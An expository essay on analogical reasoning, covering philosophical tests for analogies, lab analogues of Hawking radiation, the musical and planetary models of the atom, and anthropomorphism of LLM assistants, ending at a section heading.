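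The list of factors also shows when more likeness makes an argument weaker. In 1993, the planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes and suggested that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars despite the weaker likeness.

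Priestley's analogy passes more convincingly than Reid's. He could state the connection exactly, because it is the proof about pairs of patches. The proof assumes that the forces from different parts of the shell add together and that the matter or charge is evenly spread. Nothing then known about electricity contradicted either assumption. The inverse-square law of gravity explains why a shell of matter exerts no force on objects inside it, and a similar law for electricity would explain why there is no force inside a charged sphere.

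Both arguments still pass Bartha's tests, which he accepts may be too permissive. But passing means only that the conclusion is worth investigating.

### Norton's local facts

John Norton thinks the search for a general test is a mistake. Each new requirement deals with some bad arguments but leaves others to intuition, so philosophers keep adding conditions and never finish. He sees a further problem in Bartha's version, which carries explanations, correlations and predictions from the source to the target. A complete set of formal rules would also need rules for judging each of those.

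Norton instead looks for a fact that covers both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then joined the bright part, as sunlit peaks on Earth do at dawn, and he concluded that the Moon has mountains. The fact of analogy that justified this conclusion is that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on the Moon as it does on the Earth. The Earth was just a familiar example of an uneven body lit from one side. Galileo even calculated that the tallest mountains on the Moon were about four miles high.

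Engineers treat some analogies as Norton recommends. When hot gas flows through a cooler pipe, it loses momentum to the walls through friction and loses heat to them. According to the Reynolds analogy, the two losses are related by f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the rate of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so an engineer who finds that f is 0.02 can estimate that St is 0.0025. To find out when the equation holds, engineers measured both quantities instead of weighing likenesses and differences. They found that it is a rough approximation for turbulent gases and fails for turbulent liquids and for smooth flow.

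By this standard Reid had no case, because nobody in 1785 knew a general fact about planets that implied life on them. Priestley had a general fact about forces to rely on. Among forces that weaken as some power of the distance, whether gravitational or electrical, only an inverse-square force vanishes everywhere inside an evenly covered sphere. Together with the observation that there is no electrical influence inside, this implies Priestley's law without any appeal to gravity. The conclusion could still be wrong if the electrical force followed some other kind of rule, or if a weak force inside had escaped notice.

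Bartha agrees that Norton's account works for Galileo, but replies that in many good arguments people do not yet know the general fact and hope to find it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a perimeter of 20. A 5 × 5 square has an area of 25, while a 4 × 6 rectangle has an area of only 24. By analogy, a mathematician might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. The guess is correct. For example, with a surface area of 24, a cube has a volume of 8, while a box with a 1 × 1 base has a volume of only 5.5. A general theorem covers both cases, but the guess is reasonable without it, and someone who knew the theorem would not need the rectangles.

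Archaeologists reason in a similar way when they interpret European cave art by comparing it with the art of the San people of southern Africa, who use the same kinds of images to represent religious ideas and hallucinations. A general rule that people everywhere use such images this way would be far too broad.

Norton could answer that a mathematician who knows only the result about rectangles isn't justified in believing the one about boxes. That is true, but Bartha claims only that the box result is worth trying to prove, so the two are partly judging different conclusions.

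### Worth testing, or likely to be true

In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing compounds that might relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. Even a one-in-50 chance of this could have justified testing it on animals, because such a test costs little and a new painkiller is valuable, but doctors shouldn't prescribe a drug on those odds.

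"Plausible" can mean either worth testing or fairly probable. Bartha reads Priestley's argument as a claim that the inverse-square law was worth taking seriously, and Reid's as perhaps a claim about probability. Reid's claim would then be harder to defend, since he had no way of estimating that probability.

It is also unclear how an analogy could change a probability. In Bayesian reasoning, people revise the probability of a hypothesis H when they learn some new evidence E, using the formula

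P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

where each probability already takes account of everything else they know. In his article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha points out that the facts in an analogy are usually already known. Priestley knew how gravity behaves inside a shell. For him P(E) was 1, and so was P(E given H), which makes P(H given E) equal to P(H). A completely new hypothesis may not even have a starting probability to revise.

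Someone who followed a special rule for raising probabilities by analogy, without new evidence, could accept a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. Suppose they give a hypothesis a 20% chance today and follow a rule that will raise it to 40% tomorrow, whatever happens. Today they would sell a ticket that pays £1 if the hypothesis is true for 20 pence, which they consider a fair price. Tomorrow they would consider 40 pence fair and buy the ticket back, losing 20 pence whether or not the hypothesis is true.

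Bartha notes that Hesse was openly sceptical in her book that probability theory could make room for analogies, but more hopeful in a 1964 paper. In 1974 she proposed to make room for them by giving probabilities a built-in bias towards generalization. Suppose we know nothing about two planets. If we give a 25% chance to each possibility (life on both, on neither, only on the first, only on the second), then finding life on the first leaves the chance of life on the second at 50%. If we instead give 40% each to both and neither, and 10% each to the mixed cases, finding life on the first raises the chance for the second from 50% to 80%.

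This shows that an analogy can support a conclusion if we start with suitable probabilities, but not why we should start with them. Bartha's main objection is that the bias depends only on the form of the statements, so it is the same for good and worthless analogies. Hesse's calculation also applies to someone who learns something new about the source, but we have always known that there is life on Earth, so our starting probabilities should already reflect it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested using analogies to set those starting probabilities, as reasons to consider a new hypothesis probable enough to be worth testing.

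A new experiment on the source avoids Bartha's objection, because its result is not known in advance. Physicists have run such experiments to learn about black holes.

### Sound that cannot escape

A black hole is a region from which not even light can escape, and its boundary is called the horizon. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that a horizon should emit faint thermal radiation. In a rough picture, pairs of particles continually form in empty space and recombine, but near a horizon one particle can fall in while the other escapes. Larger black holes emit colder radiation. Radiation from a black hole with the mass of the sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and the microwave glow that fills the sky, at 2.7 degrees, would drown it out.

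In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying horizons for sound instead. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) illustrates the idea with a loudspeaker under the drain of a bathtub. If at some point the water drains faster than sound travels through it, no sound from below can get past that point. Physicists call such systems dumb holes, in the old sense of "mute".

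The equations are also alike. The equation for sound in a moving fluid contains the term c² − v², where c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the flow. The equation for a wave near a black hole of mass M has c² − 2GM/r in the same place, where c is now the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant and r is the distance from the centre. With a suitable flow, the two equations match. The horizon is where the term equals zero, which happens in the fluid where the flow moves at the speed of sound, and around a black hole at r = 2GM/c², or about three kilometres for one with the mass of the sun.

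Jeff Steinhauer (2015), in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement*, reported making a horizon for sound in rubidium gas, cooled until its atoms behaved as a single quantum object. A laser produced a sharp drop in energy that swept along the gas, and atoms sped up as they went over it. These were the speeds relative to the drop, in millimetres per second:

| | Flow | Sound | Sound moving against the flow |
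|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the horizon | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.33, so it escapes |
| Inside the horizon | 1.02 | 0.25 | −0.77, so the flow carries it back |

Steinhauer measured the radiation indirectly, by imaging the gas and looking for correlations between its density at points on either side of the horizon, which nobody could do with a real black hole. Each pair should consist of one particle of sound going out and a partner going in, so the correlation should appear between points that the two reach at the same time. It did, in data from 4,600 runs over six days. At high energies, but not at low ones, the correlation was also strong enough to indicate entanglement, a quantum connection that ordinary waves cannot have. The entanglement result assumed that sound particles of different frequencies were uncorrelated.

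Earlier water-tank experiments had shown only a stimulated form of the effect, which experimenters set off by sending in waves. A black hole would have to radiate spontaneously, as Steinhauer's gas seemed to. *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) challenged the result. In *Response to version 2 of the note* (2016), Steinhauer answered the complaint that the result fell short of the standards for a discovery by saying that the entanglement was significant at 5.7 standard deviations.

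### Can a laboratory confirm Hawking's prediction?

Even if Steinhauer's measurements are right, he made them on rubidium, not on a black hole. He has described such work as experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, but the physicist Daniel Harlow called it an "amusing feat" of engineering that would teach us nothing about black holes.

The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg sided with Steinhauer in 2017. They start from two models with the same mathematical form, one adequate for the fluid and the other for the black hole. If the fluid radiates as its model predicts, they argue, that is evidence that the black hole does too, provided there are good reasons to think that the differences between the fluid and the black hole do not matter.

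An especially worrying difference is in the physics at very short scales. Hawking's calculation traces the radiation back to waves near the horizon so short that known physics may not apply. Fluids have a similar problem, because ordinary sound cannot exist on scales smaller than the gaps between atoms. Some calculations suggest that the radiation does not depend on what happens at these scales. If several very different fluids all radiate, that supports these calculations and therefore the prediction for black holes.

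Crowther and colleagues reply that this argument assumes Hawking's model describes real black holes, which is what physicists wanted to find out. Experiments on fluids can show that anything the model describes will radiate, but not that it describes black holes. A pendulum and an electric circuit also share the same equations, but physicists can test both. Crowther and colleagues add that the best-known calculations assume that one of relativity's symmetries breaks down at very small scales, which other experiments make unlikely.

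Together with Stephan Hartmann, the three philosophers restated their case in Bayesian terms in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). This version requires only that the two models' adequacy be linked by a common assumption, that small-scale details do not matter. An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. Hawking's model has an 80% chance of fitting black holes if it is true and 40% if it is false, or 60% overall. The fluid has a 90% chance of radiating if the assumption is true and 30% if it is false. If the fluid radiates, the chance that the assumption is true rises to 75%, and the chance that the model fits black holes rises to

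0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

The mathematics is sound and no longer assumes that the model fits black holes. But the increase comes entirely from the gap between 80% and 40%. If both figures were 60%, no laboratory result would make a difference. Crowther and colleagues deny that we are entitled to assume such a gap, and find it absurd that laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole". In this example, though, the chance never exceeds 80%, however many fluids radiate.

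Physicists can check whether they believe in the gap by asking what they would have concluded if the fluid had not radiated. With the same numbers, that result should lower the chance that Hawking's model fits black holes from 60% to 45%. Anyone who would instead have blamed the apparatus, or decided that fluids are a poor guide to black holes, cannot count radiation from the fluid as strong evidence for the model.

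*What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that treating fluids and black holes as the same kind of system gives only weak support for the prediction, but that their likeness is close enough to confirm some aspects of it.

Recent work by physicists is similarly divided. An optimistic contribution to *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) accepts that many analogies in physics have misled people, but argues that these experiments have shown that the effects of horizons are universal. It does not claim that the experiments test Einstein's equations or a quantum theory of gravity. *Benasque Lectures on Gaussian Bosonic Systems and Analogue Gravity* (2025) agrees that the effect depends largely on the horizon, not on gravity itself. But a decade after Steinhauer's report, the lectures still treat it as an open question how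 to observe entanglement under realistic laboratory conditions.

*On the nature of the black hole information problem* (2025) says that directly confirming the radiation from real black holes may be out of reach for the foreseeable future, and that theory is more promising. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026), a thesis on how an expanding universe could create particles, argues that laboratory analogues can be useful without confirming anything. It credits them with changing its approach to the problem, a benefit that even Crowther and colleagues accept.

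## Two wrong analogies in atomic physics: musical harmonics and planetary orbits

Physicists still disagree about how useful laboratory analogues of black holes are, because nobody has observed the radiation from a real one. Two older analogies, both for the atom, are easier to judge because physicists have since learned how atoms work. In the nineteenth century physicists compared atoms to musical instruments, and in 1913 Niels Bohr treated them as tiny solar systems. Both analogies were wrong, but the first helped someone find a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits, and the second explained the formula.

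### Atoms as tuning forks

Glowing hydrogen gives off visible light of only four main colours, which a prism separates into red, blue-green, blue and violet lines. In 1868 the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström measured their wavelengths precisely. Every element has its own set of lines, and a gas absorbs the same colours it emits.

A tuning fork gives out a note of a certain pitch and starts to ring when a note of the same pitch reaches it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some physicists thought atoms resonated like tuning forks and searched spectra for the patterns of frequencies that a vibrating body produces. *Tuning the Atoms*, a study of the musical background to this research, reports that the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney compared the basic vibration of hydrogen to that of a violin string.

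A violin string vibrates at a lowest frequency, called the fundamental, and at whole multiples of it, called harmonics. If the fundamental is 200 vibrations a second, the harmonics are 400, 600, 800 and so on. In 1871 Stoney found that three of the four hydrogen lines fit this pattern, as the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of one fundamental.

The 20th harmonic has a twentieth of the fundamental's wavelength, so multiplying each line's wavelength by its harmonic number should always give the wavelength of the fundamental. The wavelengths that *A path to Balmer's formula* (Redžić, 2024) takes from Stoney give 13,127.9 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for the red line, 13,127.7 for the blue-green and 13,127.6 for the violet. These agree to about two parts in 100,000. For four visible wavelengths picked at random, the chance that three of them would fit this well, with the lowest harmonic number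 no higher than 20, is less than one in 50,000.

The blue line, however, would have to be harmonic number 30.24, and a string has no such harmonic. Redžić reports that Stoney could not make it fit and gave up this research.

Other physicists kept looking for harmonics in other elements, where chance could fool them much more easily. A spectrum with 100 visible lines contains 4,950 pairs. If the frequencies were random, about 300 of those pairs would match a ratio of two whole numbers no larger than 100 to within one part in 100,000. In 1881 the physicist Arthur Schuster compared the number of harmonic ratios in the spectra of several metals, including iron, with the number that chance would produce. He found no overall excess, but he suspected that an undiscovered law produced harmonic ratios in special cases, which turned out to be true of hydrogen.

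### Why Stoney's numbers were exact

Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, announced the law for hydrogen in a lecture in 1884. Redžić quotes him as saying that the direct analogy with acoustics did not give "a clearer insight". He nevertheless kept one idea from it, that the wavelengths should have a common factor. The factor he found was 364.56 nanometres, which gives the four lines when multiplied by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. These fractions look unrelated until the second is written as 16/12 and the fourth as 36/32. The numerators are then 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. The formula is therefore

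wavelength = 364.56 × n²/(n² − 4)

Frequency is inversely proportional to wavelength, so it is proportional to 1/4 − 1/n². Here are the results, with Ångström's measurements:

| Line | Measured wavelength (nanometres) | n | 1/4 − 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 656.21 | 3 | 20/144 |
| Blue-green | 486.07 | 4 | 27/144 |
| Blue | 434.01 | 5 | 30.24/144 |
| Violet | 410.12 | 6 | 32/144 |

Stoney's three numbers appear in the last column. They are whole because 4, 9, 16 and 36 all divide 144. The blue line's number is not whole because it involves 25, which does not divide 144. The ratio 20:27:32 is therefore exact, but it comes from the arithmetic of small squares, not from a vibrating string.

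Choosing a fundamental 25 times lower would restore the harmonic pattern, making the four lines the 500th, 675th, 756th and 800th harmonics. But the next line, with n = 7, would require a fundamental another 49 times lower. Any set of measured frequencies fits a harmonic series if the fundamental is low enough, so the claim means little unless the harmonic numbers are small.

The lines also crowd together as n grows and never pass 36/144, whereas a string's harmonics are evenly spaced and have no upper limit. Balmer calculated a fifth line at 396.97 nanometres without knowing that anyone had seen it. A colleague then told him that astronomers had measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet light of white stars, and the formula fitted them closely.

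In *On a New Law Connecting the Periods of Molecular Vibrations* (1897), Schuster wrote that attempts to find harmonic ratios had failed before Balmer "led the way", but he left out Balmer's debt to those attempts. Balmer omitted the discussion of overtones when he republished his results in 1885, and the formula has since seemed unconnected to earlier work.

Balmer had no physical explanation to guide him in extending the formula, so he guessed that other series of lines would have 9, 16 or another square in place of the 4. With 9, the first line would be at 833 nanometres. The German physicist Friedrich Paschen observed this series in 1908, but its first line is at about 1,875 nanometres.

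### Electrons as planets

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford concluded from experiments that nearly all of an atom's mass is in a tiny, positively charged nucleus. The nucleus attracts an electron with an inverse-square force, as the Sun attracts a planet, so Newton's mechanics allows the same circular and elliptical orbits in both cases.

But physicists also believed that any electric charge moving in a circle gives off light and loses energy. Bohr (1913), in *On the constitution of atoms and molecules*, pointed out that the electron would therefore circle faster and faster in ever smaller orbits until it reached the nucleus. For hydrogen, this would take less than a ten-billionth of a second. The frequency of the light would rise continuously, so its spectrum would have no sharp lines.

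Bohr kept the orbits but allowed only some of them. He assumed that an electron obeys ordinary mechanics and emits nothing while it stays in an allowed orbit, but emits light of a single frequency when it drops to a lower one. The energy it loses equals that frequency times Planck's constant. He admitted that this contradicted the accepted theory of electricity, but thought the experiments required it.

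The rule for the allowed orbits is now usually written as

mvr = nh/2π

where m is the electron's mass, v its speed, r the radius of the orbit and n a whole number. For a circular orbit, the electrical attraction Ke²/r² must also equal mv²/r, where e is the electron's charge and K sets the strength of the electric force. Eliminating v gives r = n²h²/(4π²mKe²), or n² × 0.0529 nanometres. The kinetic energy is Ke²/2r and the potential energy is −Ke²/r, so the total is −Ke²/2r. In electronvolts, a unit suited to single electrons, this is

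E = −13.6/n²

The second level is at −3.40 electronvolts and the third at −1.51, so an electron that drops from the third to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts. The wavelength of light in nanometres is about 1,240 divided by its photon energy in electronvolts, so this light has a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which is that of hydrogen's red line. A drop from any higher level n to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/n²) electronvolts, which is equivalent to Balmer's formula. Drops to the third level give Paschen's series at the right wavelengths.

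Bohr calculated the constant in the formula from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, and his result agreed with the measured value to within experimental error. He doesn't seem to have designed the theory to fit the formula. *Early Atomic Models* (2012) reports that he always said he was well into the work before he learned of the formula, and a February 1913 list of his main ideas does not mention spectra.

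According to the same history, Bohr's real break with earlier models was to drop the assumption that light has the frequency of something moving in the atom, as sound has the frequency of a vibrating string. In his model, an electron circles 244 trillion times a second in the third orbit and 822 trillion times a second in the second, but the red light it emits when it drops from the third to the second has a frequency of 457 trillion cycles a second.

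The musical analogy is nearly right for very large orbits. When an electron drops from the 100th level to the 99th, 98th or 97th, the light it emits has 1.02, 2.06 or 3.14 times the frequency of its motion in the 100th orbit, close to a fundamental and its first two harmonics. Stoney had looked for harmonics in light from small orbits, where the pattern fails.

The orbits, unlike the energies alone, also helped explain why astronomers had seen 33 lines of Balmer's series in some stars when experimenters had seen only 12 in laboratory tubes. Bohr noted that the width of an orbit grows as n², so the 33rd orbit is over a thousand times as wide as the first. An atom that wide needs a very thin gas around it, and only something as large as a star has enough thin gas to give a visible amount of light.

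### Helium with one electron and with two

A theory built to describe hydrogen had to be tested on something other than hydrogen. In 1896 Williamina Fleming, who examined photographic plates at the Harvard College Observatory, measured an unfamiliar series of lines in the star Zeta Puppis. The observatory's director, Edward Pickering, first attributed them to an unknown element. A year later he attributed them to hydrogen, because a small change to Balmer's formula made it fit both the new lines and hydrogen's known series.

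Bohr attributed them to helium that had lost one of its two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which makes every energy four times as large, or −54.4/n². A drop to the fourth level then releases

54.4 × (1/16 − 1/n²) = 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/(n/2)²)

This is Balmer's formula with n/2 in place of n. Lines with even n fall almost exactly on hydrogen lines, and those with odd n fall between them, which is why the series had looked like hydrogen's.

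The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio between the constants for helium and hydrogen was 4.0016, when Bohr's theory gave exactly 4. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, but it moves slightly as the electron goes round it, just as the Sun does because of its planets (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024, *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model*). The helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as hydrogen's, so it moves less. Allowing for this changed the predicted ratio to 4.00163. Fowler accepted the correction, and when Albert Einstein heard of the result, he said that Bohr's theory "must then be right".

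Bohr's model failed for helium with both its electrons. Bohr placed them on opposite sides of one circular orbit. Each electron is attracted by two units of charge in the nucleus and repelled by the other electron's one unit at twice the distance, which cancels a quarter of a unit and leaves an effective charge of 1.75. The total energy is therefore −2 × 13.6 × 1.75², or −83.3 electronvolts. With one electron gone, it is −54.4 electronvolts, so removing that electron should take about 28.9. Gimeno and Xipell (2025), in *Blurred orbits and blurred particles*, give 28.8 as the figure calculated at the time, against a measured value of 25.4.

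Physicists tried several other arrangements. In one, by Alfred Landé, the electrons moved in circles of different sizes. This left the outer electron exposed, so the atom should have reacted easily with others, which helium does not. In the most promising arrangement, the two circles were tilted relative to each other. After long calculations, John Van Vleck found in 1922 that it gave 20.7 electronvolts, further from the measurement than Bohr's figure.

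Some accounts report smaller errors because they use the total energy of both electrons. *Rise and fall of the old quantum theory* (2008) calls Bohr's value surprisingly close, within 5%, and *Coulomb oscillations as a remedy for the helium atom* (2007) puts the later models about 5% off in the other direction. The energy needed to remove one electron is a small difference between two large numbers, so the same error is a much larger share of it. By either measure, the theory was far less accurate than it had been for one electron. The quantum mechanics that replaced it was much more accurate. *Quantum Field Theory and the Helium Atom* reports that Egil Hylleraas calculated 1.8065 units of 13.6 electronvolts, compared with a measured value of 1.807.

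The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the model, in Mary Hesse's terms, as having a positive analogy to hydrogen and neutral analogies that turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron. The model also failed for the hydrogen molecule ion, which has one electron and two nuclei. Wolfgang Pauli used it to calculate the ion's lowest energy as −0.52 in the same units. A hydrogen atom and a separate nucleus have −1, so by this calculation the ion should have fallen apart at once. Experiments later showed that it is stable, at −1.20.

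Even for hydrogen, Bohr's model describes the electron's motion incorrectly, though it gives the right energies. Quantum mechanics gives the same energies, −13.6/n² eV, but in the lowest level the electron has no orbital angular momentum (mvr in Bohr's model), so it cannot be circling the nucleus.

### What the physicists could have known

The musical analogy suggested that the spectral lines would follow some numerical order, which led Balmer to look for a common factor. It did not supply the formula or predict any wavelength correctly. The planetary analogy supplied equations that gave definite energies once Bohr had added his rule. Even the correction that satisfied Fowler came from treating the atom as a small solar system.

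Stoney knew about the blue line, which was one warning against his analogy. Another was that many vibrating objects have no harmonics. The second-lowest tone of a tuning fork has about 6.3 times the frequency of the lowest, and the tones of bells and drums are not whole-number multiples either. Even if atoms did vibrate, whole-number ratios would follow only if they vibrated like strings. In 1897, after Balmer's work, Lord Rayleigh added a further warning that the equations for vibrating bodies naturally give the square of the frequency, whereas the formulas for spectra were simple in the frequency itself.

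The planetary analogy had a worse fault from the start, since accepted physics implied that an orbiting electron would fall into the nucleus. A test like Paul Bartha's, which rejects an analogy if the target is known to lack something essential, would have ruled it out. Bohr avoided the problem by changing the physical laws for the atom, though nothing about planets suggested the change. Nobody could have known beforehand that this would work. The model's success with ionized helium was strong evidence that it did, because Bohr had no adjustable number left to fit the result.

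The trouble with neutral helium was easier to foresee. Jupiter's pull on the Earth is never more than about one 18,000th of the Sun's, so astronomers can calculate the Earth's orbit as if Jupiter were absent and then make small corrections. But in Bohr's helium atom, the electrons repel each other with an eighth of the force that the nucleus exerts on each of them. Physicists could have worked this out in 1913, and it was a good reason to expect difficult calculations. It did not show that the orbits themselves were the problem, and physicists took about another ten years to accept that they were.

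### Analogies that shape the data

Scientists abandoned both analogies because measurements contradicted them, but measurements do not always expose a wrong analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article cites the historian Nancy Stepan on the danger that an unproductive analogy becomes entrenched because it leads scientists to "construct… data that conform to it". Stepan studied the nineteenth-century comparison of women with supposedly "lower" races. Scientists who believed in this analogy measured features in which they expected the two groups to be alike, such as brain weight and jaw shape, and treated the similarities they found as confirmation.

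Ångström's measurements were harder to adjust to fit the analogy, because he published all four wavelengths, to several figures, before Stoney looked for harmonics in them. Anyone could therefore check the blue line. A physicist who searched the hundreds of lines of iron for harmonic pairs and published only the successes could have made the analogy look plausible for much longer. Schuster's comparison with chance protected against this.

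The misidentification of the lines from Zeta Puppis came closer to becoming entrenched. Pickering attributed them to hydrogen because they resembled Balmer's series. In 1912 Fowler produced lines of the same family in a tube containing both hydrogen and helium, and he too attributed them to hydrogen. Every new photograph of such a mixture would have seemed to support that attribution. In 1913 Evan Evans, working in Rutherford's laboratory, obtained one of the disputed lines from helium in which he could detect no hydrogen.

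## Anthropomorphism and the errors it causes about AI

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, especially mental ones, to something that is not human. People who anthropomorphize AI reason about a computer system by analogy with the human mind. Today that system is usually an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text. Someone who expects an assistant to take offence at an insult, or to keep a promise, is reasoning from what they know about people.

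*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, defines anthropomorphism as treating a system as if it had human-like understanding, concern or independence, whether or not its workings or behaviour justify this. A conclusion reached this way may be right or wrong, as with any analogy, so calling a claim anthropomorphic does not show that it is false.

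### The ELIZA effect, human-like design and the intentional stance

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Some users credited it with understanding and empathy. The term "ELIZA effect" now means reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify, which makes it a mistake by definition, unlike anthropomorphism in general.

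The maker of a system can make it seem human by giving it a name, a voice or a habit of writing "I". People also anthropomorphize things that nobody designed to seem human. In one experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving shapes, and viewers described a story of pursuit, fear and escape.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them, without claiming that it has a mind. Someone playing against a chess program can guess its next move by assuming that it "wants" to protect its queen, which is far easier than tracing the calculation. But it would be a mistake to infer that the program will be disappointed if it loses, because success at predicting moves is no evidence about feelings.

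### Why people see a mind in a chatbot

People know their own minds better than anything else, so human motives come to mind first when something behaves unpredictably. Freire and colleagues also report an evolutionary explanation. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, but the reverse mistake can be fatal, so our ancestors may have done better by seeing intentions too readily.

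Language makes AI seem much more like a person. Until recently, only people could give long, original and relevant answers on almost any subject, and Descartes considered this ability the one reliable outward sign of thought. LLMs now give such answers too, and users may respond to them as if to a person even when they know they are talking to a computer.

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, then describe what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot grasped their point of view, and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Yet when a questionnaire asked about consciousness directly, 75% rated the chatbot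 as conscious. The question may have suggested the answer, so surveys like this could overstate how many users think of a chatbot as conscious.

Writing style also seems to matter more than appearance when people judge how human an AI is. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs for an AI adviser. Even with a human name and photograph, the adviser seemed clearly less human when it wrote like a machine.

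### Denying an ability because it is not human

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the opposite error, in which people hold LLMs to human standards without good reason and refuse to recognize an ability that works differently from the human one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial".

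One form of the bias is to treat every failed test as proof that the ability is missing. A nervous student can fail an exam on material the student understands. Nervousness doesn't explain an LLM's failures, but other obstacles can also hide an ability. For example, to test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, researchers can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or they can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the first also tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar.

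Testing people and models under unequal conditions can have a similar effect. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

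The other form of the bias concerns how a system gets its answers. A model that had memorized a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but one that had found a general method could, even if no person adds that way. Millière and Rathkopf object to critics who dismiss the second model only because its method is not ours.

Millière and Rathkopf don't think a system must match the human version of an ability to count as having it. A critic can reply that the human version is the right standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and LLMs learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities. But if the definition of adding included having neurons, no experiment could show that a computer adds.

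Their argument also risks letting defenders of LLMs blame almost any failure on some obstacle. For example, LLMs matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ), but did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which LLMs do badly. The defenders may be right, and researchers can check by removing the obstacle and running the test again, as the researcher did with the nested sentences.

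### A person and an AI assistant compared

Anthropomorphism and anthropocentric bias are both errors about which human features carry over to AI. A table like the one Mary Hesse used for analogies can help to sort them:

| Feature | Person (source) | AI assistant (target) | Part of the analogy | Everyday inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent dialogue | Yes | Yes | Positive | Supports "I can explain what I want in ordinary words" |
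| Solves many kinds of task | Yes | Yes | Positive | Supports "It wrote my last three letters well, so it can probably write this one" |
| Conversations at one time | Usually one | One model runs a great many | Negative | Blocks "That mistake was just one adviser having a bad day" |
| Lasting change after a conversation | Learns from it | Weights normally stay fixed | Negative | Blocks "I corrected it yesterday, so it knows better today" |
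| Reports about its own inner states | Partly reliable | Unknown | Neutral | Leaves open "It told me why it did that, so that must be why" |

Even the features that LLMs share with people support fewer conclusions about an LLM than about a person. Someone who talks fluently about heart disease has usually studied it, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge. An LLM's fluency comes from predicting text of every kind, and it can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

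The number of conversations matters because errors can repeat. If one doctor in a town misreads a label, the other doctors probably won't, but a model that misreads it may be making the same mistake in thousands of other conversations.

The memory feature in many assistants does not contradict the row about lasting change. In computing, "memory" refers to stored data, as *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, points out. A correction can carry over if the software saves a note of it and supplies the note to the model next time. Otherwise, the user has to make the correction again.

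Anthropomorphism can lead people to expect a chatbot to explain its own behavior. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for the advocacy group EPIC, gives two examples. After X briefly suspended its chatbot Grok, users asked Grok why and got inconsistent answers. Elon Musk then posted that the suspension had been "a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason. In the other case, a mother asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong in conversations during which her son became manic and delusional, and it produced a long confession of its failings. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji conclude that such systems cannot reflect on their outputs at all.

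The examples don't establish that much. The reason for Grok's suspension was a fact about X, not about Grok's internal states, and an employee locked out of the office might not know why either. ChatGPT's confession could have been accurate, or it could have just been typical of how people write about their mistakes. To find out which, someone would have to compare the confession with measurements of what happened inside the model. Until someone does that, a user should not treat an assistant's explanation as a first-hand report of what happened inside it.

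### Human words in research papers

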